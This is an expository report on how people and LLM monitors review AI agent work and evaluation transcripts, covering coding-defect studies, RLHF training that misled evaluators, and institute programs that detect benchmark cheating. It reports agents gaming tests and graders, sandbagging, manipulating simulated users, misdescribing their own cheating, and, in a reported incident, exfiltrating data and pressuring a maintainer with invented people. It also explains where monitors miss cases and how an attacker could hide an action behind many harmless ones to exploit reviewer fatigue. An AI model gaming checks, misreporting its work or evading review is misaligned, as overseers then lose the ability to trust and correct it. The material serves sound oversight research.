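| An approved charge of \$50 and a cancelled charge of \$20 | \$50 | \$50 |
| An approved charge of \$50 and a refund of \$50 | \$0 | \$50 |

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect. The counts below cover all six tasks, with BILLING as the illustration.

| Where the review broke down | What this would look like in BILLING | Unresolved defects |
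|---|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required checks | Handing in the code as soon as it passes | 6 |
| Only generic checking | Rerunning the example from the brief, or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Checking for a different problem | Testing a cancelled charge | 5 |
| Not recognizing a revealing result | Seeing a total of \$50 after a full refund and accepting it | 5 |
| Recognizing the defect but not repairing it | Noticing the missing refund but handing in code that still gets it wrong | 4 |

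Of the 28 resolved defects, participants found 26 through checks aimed at a relevant requirement and two in other ways. Classifying people's actions this way takes some judgment, and two researchers who separately coded a sample of the messages and tests agreed on 75 percent of them.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that exposed the defect. When participants did, they recognized the problem in 30 of 35 cases (86 percent). This is encouraging for automated search, which can supply runs that expose defects. But someone who decides to test a refund is already thinking about refunds and knows what the total should be, while a reviewer who came across the same run among 200 others might not look at the total.

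The second round went better mainly because participants checked more effectively. They went beyond the required checks on about 91 percent of silent-defect tasks in both rounds. But when they had a result that exposed the defect, they recognized it in 19 of 20 cases in the second round, compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

The catch rate used elsewhere counts every defect a reviewer recognizes, even if the reviewer doesn't repair it. By that measure, participants caught between 42 and 45 percent of the silent defects, depending on how the two defects found in other ways are counted. The researchers give no false-alarm rate, such as how often participants "repaired" code that was already correct.

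### High confidence after a miss

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where they had failed to resolve a silent defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 after a success and 4.1 after a failure, a difference too small to use for deciding which work to check again.

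Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Participants judged whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what a function does. They identified 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy here, so the benefit of skill in the silent-defect study may not carry over to other kinds of review.

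People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught a defect. In the silent-defect study, these ratings averaged 4.1 when people caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Of the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed the other, 10 gave a higher rating for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterward, and finding a defect could itself have made them feel thorough.

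### Why longer reviews may not catch more

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. At least some of the extra time was a result of catching the defect, because the first figure includes time spent repairing the code and testing it again, while someone who noticed nothing could hand in the work without doing either. The difference therefore doesn't show that people catch more if they take longer.

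Comparing the tasks also gives reason to doubt that more time helps. BILLING was the quickest task on average and had the highest success rate. Participants spent longer on CONFLICTS, but all but one of them missed the defect, and more time with the wrong test would not have helped them.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment had no repair step, but participants still took longer when they correctly rejected a bad assertion than when they accepted one (123 seconds compared with 97). That gap is much smaller in proportion, but it suggests that repair doesn't explain all of the extra time. Participants may have taken longer because they already suspected the assertion was wrong. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they usually began to suspect an assertion was wrong before they looked for a counterexample. Researchers would have to assign time limits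 at random to find out whether more time causes more catches, which neither study did.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing, eye movements and heart rate. Participants weren't typing for 62 percent of the time on resolved tasks and 43 percent on unresolved ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish resolved tasks from unresolved ones.

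### A warning that may wear off after one success

A visible failure might make people more careful with the next task. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that when an AI cited a nonexistent article, it "snapped me out of it". Because the task order varied, the researchers could look for this effect.

| Order within each round | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
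| Silent defect before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Silent defect directly after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| One correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The drop from 50 to 9 percent was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 9 percent comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. For those six, the silent defect was also always the last task in the round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish. The counts in the table add up to 27 resolved defects instead of 28, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off.

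The first row isn't a clean baseline either. Each participant had the same order in both rounds, so everyone in that row had already seen a visible failure by the start of the second round. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one. The results are consistent with a brief warning effect that one success can undo, but they are weak evidence for it.

Records of real code reviews show a slower change in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

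The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may have improved and deserved more approvals. The data can't show which, because nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work, probably because the changes waited longer in a queue. This is another reason not to treat time as a measure of care.

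### Training a model on what evaluators approve

The faults in the silent-defect study were fixed in advance, but training can also change what faults look like. The robot hand, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

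Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, while others wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

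People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to the questions. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Judgments that were wrong, before training | After training | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training |
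|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved them more often. Evaluators caught about 70 percent of wrong programs before training and 52 percent after, even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

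*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the experiment's code and cast doubt on the explanation. In the question task, the reward program never received the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check the answer. The model in training received such a short extract that it lacked the information to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions.

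The critics repeated the training with the general-preference reward. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had barely changed in the original study. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the programming setup also cut off some of the problem descriptions, but in a longer version of their critique they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues defend limiting the information, which they say was meant to imitate human judges who lack time to read everything.

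The human results still show that reviewers can get worse at judging outputs when training rewards whatever looks right. They are much weaker evidence that well-designed training on human feedback would have this effect.

Other experiments support this concern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with the rest. In *RLHS* (2025), satisfaction ratings rose during standard training while the benefit to users fell.

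Some evidence suggests that training on weak tests doesn't teach coding models to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded small models for passing about three tests per task, then used about a hundred other tests per task to find wrong programs that had earned the reward. The share of such programs was already high at the start of training and didn't grow over 400 training steps. The untrained models had been making the same mistakes. Larger models or longer training could give a different result, and Zhang didn't test whether the wrong programs became harder for people to judge. Reviewers may still have to deal with wrong code that passes weak tests, even if training never taught a model to write it.

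## Reviewing thousands of evaluation transcripts at government institutes

Government institutes that test AI models can have thousands of agent traces to review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which call these traces transcripts, have both described using programs to search them and having people read only some.

### 6,390 attempts to find a hidden flag

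In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), UK AISI examined nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to find a secret string of text, called a flag, by breaking into a computer system or analyzing its software. Each model made ten attempts at each task, which gives 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many had more than 10,000 words.

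The researchers wanted to know whether the share of tasks a model solved was a fair measure of its ability. They began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. Some models had refused to do the task, some had given up partway, and others had repeated themselves or become incoherent. The researchers then used programs to check how common these problems were:

- They counted the messages and tool calls in the transcripts.
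- They searched for fixed phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".
- They had a language model, GPT-4.1, read a subset of transcripts one message at a time and mark any message that contained a given statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved.

The counts revealed the most serious problem. About 30 percent of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 percent of the model's own messages in them were refusals. It typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, so its success rate couldn't be used to measure its ability. On ten tasks that no model solved, three other models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60 percent of their messages.

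Almost anyone would recognize 800 messages of apology as a problem. Cheating is harder to recognize, and the researchers in this study were unlikely to find it because they read only failed attempts, and an agent that succeeds by cheating passes. The transcripts they read also influenced which problems they searched for.

Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less, since successful attempts were shorter. The researchers checked some of GPT-4.1's answers by hand, but they write that a statistical check would have been better. They also recommend a stricter procedure for manual reading, using a sampling method that puts an upper limit on how common an unseen problem could be.

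### Three models look for cheating

CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025) define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Cheating in this sense is close to an intent violation in a run that satisfies the specification.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the search system, in which three language models review each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new. They also receive the task's score and information about the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it finds, a model gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages.

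The published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can also hide a correct minority rating. If the three confidences were 9, 3 and 2 (invented numbers), the average would be 4.7 and the case would drop out, even if the first model had detected something the others missed.

During development, people read flagged transcripts and used their judgments to improve the reviewer models' instructions. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with "overzealous" models that flagged, for example, every internet search, because people could then remove the false alarms with less risk of missing a whole type of cheating. They saved their judgments for later tests and looked at cases where the models disagreed, often because a rule was unclear. People also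 confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

CAISI sometimes decided that the written rule was wrong. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, the instructions had forbidden looking up any additional information about the flaw. CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code, as human security researchers often do, so it rewrote the rule to allow this. Clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from the reviewer models.

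| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Transcripts with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass its tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

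In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic grader checked only whether the server was down, so the run passed.

The percentages for SWE-bench Verified come from only seven cases. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, or 2,490 runs in all, and found two runs in which the agent copied from newer code and five in which it wrote code to suit the tests. If the reviewer models missed seven more, the true total would be twice as high. CAISI acknowledges that its system may miss cases and treats the rates as lower bounds.

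### The transcripts nobody reads

When people check only flagged transcripts, they correct false alarms much more than misses. If a reviewer model flags an honest run, a person reads it and can adjust the model's instructions, but if the model misses cheating, nobody opens the transcript to find the mistake. Repeated corrections could even increase the number of misses, because an instruction that prevents false alarms may also exclude some real cases.

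*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used a similar arrangement to study cheating on 154 programming problems. The researchers left the test files where agents could read or change them. They checked solutions from three commercial coding agents with five LLM judges, hidden tests and a program that detected changes to the test files. If any of these flagged a solution, a person made the final decision. People reviewed 27 problems in total and spot-checked some unflagged solutions. The researchers assumed the rest were honest.

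They then compared LLM judges on 308 solutions from two of the agents. People had confirmed cheating in 12 of these, and GPT-5 caught 10 of the 12, or 83 percent. But at least 281 of the 308 never received a full human review, and the 83 percent rate depends on those solutions being free of cheating. If only three of them contained cheating that GPT-5 had missed, the rate would fall to 10 of 15, or 67 percent.

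Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many dishonest solutions could pass all the tests and also get past the judge. This is reasonable, because hidden tests and language models tend to make different mistakes. But in three cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed the hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

MALT, a larger collection of 10,919 transcripts from software and research tasks, gives some idea of how many cases might go unnoticed. Researchers at METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, found possible cheating through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. METR employees and contractors then reviewed every transcript labeled as containing unwanted behavior and some of the apparently harmless ones. METR doesn't report how often reviewers agreed.

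| Transcripts | Number | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behavior that arose without prompting | 171 | Yes |
| Unwanted behavior that researchers asked the model to show | 1,505 | Yes |
| Confirmed harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

METR estimates that 6 percent of the labels in the last group are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, almost three times the 171 in which people found unwanted behavior that nobody had prompted. Many of the 490 could be minor, since the labels also cover behavior such as giving up early.

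The estimate is shaky because METR based it on the transcripts that people had reviewed. Of the 1,014 transcripts reviewers confirmed as harmless, 988 came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only four of the 8,229 unread transcripts did. The true error rate among the unread transcripts could be much higher or lower.

METR also used the reviewed transcripts to test LLM monitors. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, roughly the share of runs METR has time to review during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87 percent of reward hacking. They caught 78 percent of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to sandbag, and METR warns that these examples are often obvious.

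The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but it changed the clock so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR found a few obvious cases by other means that its monitors had missed.

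An institute could estimate its misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. In a large collection where a share $p$ of the unflagged transcripts contain cheating, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1 percent, this chance falls below 5 percent at about 300 transcripts. An institute that read 300 and found nothing could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 percent. To rule out a rate of 0.2 percent, it would have to read about 1,500. These figures assume that readers recognize every case, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last web-agent study recognized only about half of the wrong answers. Readers who did no better would need samples about twice as large.

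Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend focusing on reducing misses when searching for rare, dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. Reviewers can easily discard the false alarms if the actions are rare and easy to recognize. Their workload depends on the number of transcripts and how long each takes to read.

### New programs in 2026

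UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes an LLM monitor that looks for cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand, which gives an estimate of how many cases it misses. That estimate may be too low, because the test can't include cheating that people failed to recognize.

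Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. When researchers asked about these runs, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so a reviewer who relied on the agent's own account would miss many cases. AISI also has people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It reports no successful cheating in those results, but acknowledges that this covers only what it has caught.

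According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the two institutes and other evaluators wrote a joint guide to building and testing automated searches, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). It includes example searches for refusals and for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. These searches run in Inspect Scout, AISI's scanning tool. *Transect* (2026) describes a system built on the same tool that turns a long transcript into a report of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages. The links make flagged passages quicker to check, but reviewers still need a reason to look at passages the report leaves out.

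UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a serious case discovered in July 2026, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then examined the agent's activity and found that it had tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. The agent had invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

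AISI stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs, the earliest from three days before the alert. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents while they worked and is now adding one. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed.

### Evidence outside the transcript

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from a transcript whether an agent cheated successfully. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent tried to alter saved files that Lean might reuse, but abandoned the attempt. It also changed its proof file to switch off Lean's central check, then submitted an invalid proof and received full marks.

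The transcript contains both attempts. To find out which one affected the score, a reviewer needs a record of what the grader received. That record shows the submission included the change to the proof file but not the altered saved files. The grader's code shows what the grader will accept. In some tasks, for example, the grader opened the agent's file in a way that also ran any program hidden inside it. A reviewer who didn't know this might see only an ordinary output file.

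Zheng and colleagues built a system that collects such records and combines automatic rules with several LLM auditors. They tested it on 60 tasks, choosing cases where inspecting the task beforehand couldn't settle whether an agent had cheated. The test included 60 runs with exploits and 84 honest runs.

BenchShield flagged 50 of the 60 exploits and 3 of the 84 honest runs. It gave no verdict on 18 runs, and 96 percent of its verdicts on the others were correct. For comparison, an LLM judged whether the agent had cheated using only the task, the transcript and the result. Its accuracy was 36 percent.

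The LLM did worse than chance, which suggests that these transcripts were unusually misleading. One possible reason is that 34 of the honest runs simply executed the task's official solution, and a correct answer with no work leading up to it could easily look stolen. METR's monitors caught most cheating from transcripts alone, so the 36 percent probably doesn't apply to ordinary runs. BenchShield also has rules and specialized auditors that the LLM lacked, which may explain some of its advantage.

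This comparison tested a model, and nobody has run the same test on people, but there are signs that people need the extra records too. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators independently review each of 456 transcripts. Many contained attempts to cheat that had no effect on the grader, and the annotators could judge these only because the grader's output and score records were still available. The annotators also found that a typical agent first tried to cheat about 60 percent of the way through a run, after doing legitimate work, so a person who reads only the beginning and the end could miss it.

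Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the grader's input, scoring rules and decision with every transcript. Reviewers need the transcript too, because the grader's records can look normal when an agent has cheated. In another BenchShield example, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent analyzed the records, while another downloaded the answers from a public website and converted them to the required format. Both submitted acceptable files and received full marks. The second agent's transcript showed the download, but a reviewer had to recognize that the downloaded files contained the answers.

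## Rare targets and tired reviewers

Most of the transcripts that no program flags are harmless. A person who reads a sample of them might miss the few bad ones because they are so rare, or because hours of reading are tiring. Long, uneventful reviews involve both problems, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because bad transcripts are just as rare for a rested reader.

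### Cancers that radiologists miss when cancer is rare

When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in simulated X-ray images of baggage. Cutting the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

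Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, and added them to the daily work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancers at about 1 percent of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

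The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but 12 percent in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers in the session found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less motivated. Tiredness is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the radiologists did better in the session, where they read 100 cases in a row.

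People also seem more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen dozens of blocked fire exits could miss the one robot that drags a cable loose.

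### The threshold for calling a trace unwanted

*Signal detection theory* uses two quantities to describe a reviewer. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell unwanted behavior from acceptable behavior. The *criterion* is how suspicious the reviewer must be before flagging a trace.

Suppose each trace gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for acceptable traces and 2 for unwanted ones. The reviewer flags every trace above a threshold. The table shows what happens with 1,000 traces, 10 of them unwanted.

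| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Violations missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | 157 | 159 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 23 | 28 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The reviewer's sensitivity is the same in every row. A threshold of 3.3 gives the fewest mistakes, but the reviewer then misses nine violations out of ten. If half the traces were unwanted, the best threshold would be 1.0. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to be more reluctant to flag rare things if all mistakes are equally bad, but in safety reviews a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm.

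Researchers work backward from the rates they observe. Write $H$ for the catch rate, $F$ for the false-alarm rate, and $z(x)$ for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $x$ of the curve below it. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $d'$ is the sensitivity and a larger $c$ means more reluctance to flag. Applying these formulas to the radiologists' overall rates gives rough values.

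| Setting | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Session, 50% cancers | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

The radiologists in the clinic appeared more reluctant to flag a case and worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Chen and Howe also conclude from these data that low prevalence reduced sensitivity. But the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from only 50 healthy cases, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

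A larger body of evidence suggests that rare targets mainly affect the criterion, or how willing people are to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average effect size of 1.80. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by an average of 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.80 average.

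Caruso and colleagues also describe a *quitting threshold*, which is how long a person will search before deciding nothing is there. When targets are rare, people may give up sooner. This could matter a lot for long traces, where a reviewer has to decide when to stop reading.

In the combined studies, people became even more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Trace reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how reluctant they become.

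Without feedback, the effect can reverse. When people sort things into categories one at a time and one category becomes rare, they may start to include borderline cases they would have left out earlier. An owner who hasn't seen a blocked exit for days might begin to object to pallets that are only near an exit. This reversal is less certain in search tasks. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed people's extra reluctance to flag rare targets but didn't reliably make them flag more.

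### Attention during a long session

In Britain in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth began the experimental study of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for infrequent signals. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. This fall in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*.

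A double step in Mackworth's task lasts only a moment, so anyone whose attention drifts will miss it and can't go back. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with screening, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A person reading a finished trace can also go back. Approving an agent's actions while it works is closer to Mackworth's task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe live records that are long, dense and produced quickly, and that can change or disappear before anyone reads them.

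People may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts, even when the target stays in view. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, rarity and lapses of attention are partly the same problem, though people's minds can wander long before they are tired.

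An experiment on traces could separate the effects of rarity and time on task by varying both. Some reviewers would get sets in which half the traces contain a violation, and others sets in which 2 percent do. The researchers would then compare catch rates early and late in each session. A difference between the groups from the start would suggest an effect of rarity, and a decline in both groups would suggest an effect of time on task. Records of real reviews can't separate the two so easily. For example, the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among people reviewing agents' code fit either explanation.

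### How rare violations are in trace review

How rare violations are depends largely on where the traces come from. A successful falsification search can give reviewers only counterexamples. Many will show real faults, so reviewers have little reason to expect that nothing is wrong. They do come to expect that when they review a sample of ordinary runs by a well-behaved agent. CAISI confirmed successful cheating in about 0.3 percent of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. Cancer is about as rare in breast screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

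In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory check agents' work. They argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. The prevalence effect would lead to the same prediction. Long traces also make review harder, because one bad command among 800 messages is a rare target even if every trace contains one.

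The size of the effect in trace review is unknown. In one of the search experiments described below, students took about three seconds to decide that a letter was absent from a display. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last web-agent study took about four minutes to recognize a wrong answer. At that pace, reviewing 250 traces would take almost 17 hours, so reviewers might need days to learn how rare violations are. The students also knew what they were looking for, while a trace reviewer may have to recognize a kind of violation nobody has described.

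### A simulated reviewer who wears out

If reviewers tire, asking them to check more could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In it, a program scores each action a coding agent proposes and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. Lowering the threshold sends the person more actions.

Turan assumes that the person catches every dangerous action at first and then gets steadily worse. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

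$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses 2 percentage points with each further review until the chance reaches 20 percent at review 65. An extra harmless action early in the queue moves every later action back one place. Any dangerous action that was due between places 25 and 64 then becomes slightly more likely to get through.

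Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labeled actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by placing one malicious action after many harmless ones. Suppose the program sends 88 percent of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 44, so the malicious action is the 45th review. It is 20 past capacity and has a 40 percent chance of approval. If the program sent only 26 percent of harmless actions, the attacker would need about 100 of them before the reviewer began to miss anything.

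These figures use an assumed decline in reviewers' performance from fatigue, not a measured one. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption and calls for a study that measures the decline in people who review agents' actions. If the decline is gentler than assumed, reviewing everything could be safest.

A fresh reviewer in the simulation never misses anything, but participants in the web-agent and silent-defect studies missed about half of the problems or more. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. The simulation leaves out the effect of rarity, since 83 of its 125 actions are dangerous. In practice, most actions sent for approval are probably harmless, and a reviewer might start approving them automatically well before getting tired.

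### Planting known violations

One way to counter the prevalence effect is to add known targets so that targets seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students look for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers mixed 50 extra displays into 250 ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, which the researchers pointed out after the student answered. With the extra displays added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

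Planted cases may train reviewers to spot only the kinds of behavior that were planted. Becker and colleagues tested this by having 160 students look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. When one planted target in five was the second letter, they improved at finding it only slightly.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes overall. A warehouse reviewer who kept finding planted examples of blocked exits might likewise watch the pallets and overlook the cable.

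The objection may be weaker for violations that people see as the same kind of thing. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. Seeing a water bottle frequently did not help them find a rare gun. Planted violations should therefore be as varied as possible. A falsification search can help supply them, once people have confirmed which of its traces are unwanted.

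Planting can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of spending the same effort on simulated mammograms. In one, two students examined each image and another settled disagreements. In the other, one student examined each image, with enough planted targets added to raise prevalence from 4 to 44 percent, and others reviewed the student's answers. When the targets were blurred discs that resembled harmless ones, planting helped students find more targets but nearly tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20 percent. Students were no better at telling targets from harmless discs, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 students searched with planted targets, but planting may carry the same risk in trace review, where many violations are open to dispute.

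Researchers have also tried grouping targets together instead of scattering them. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. The screeners got better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. But Chen and Howe cite other experiments in which the benefit faded within a few dozen images. Programmers in the silent-defect study may have had a similarly brief boost after a visible failure.

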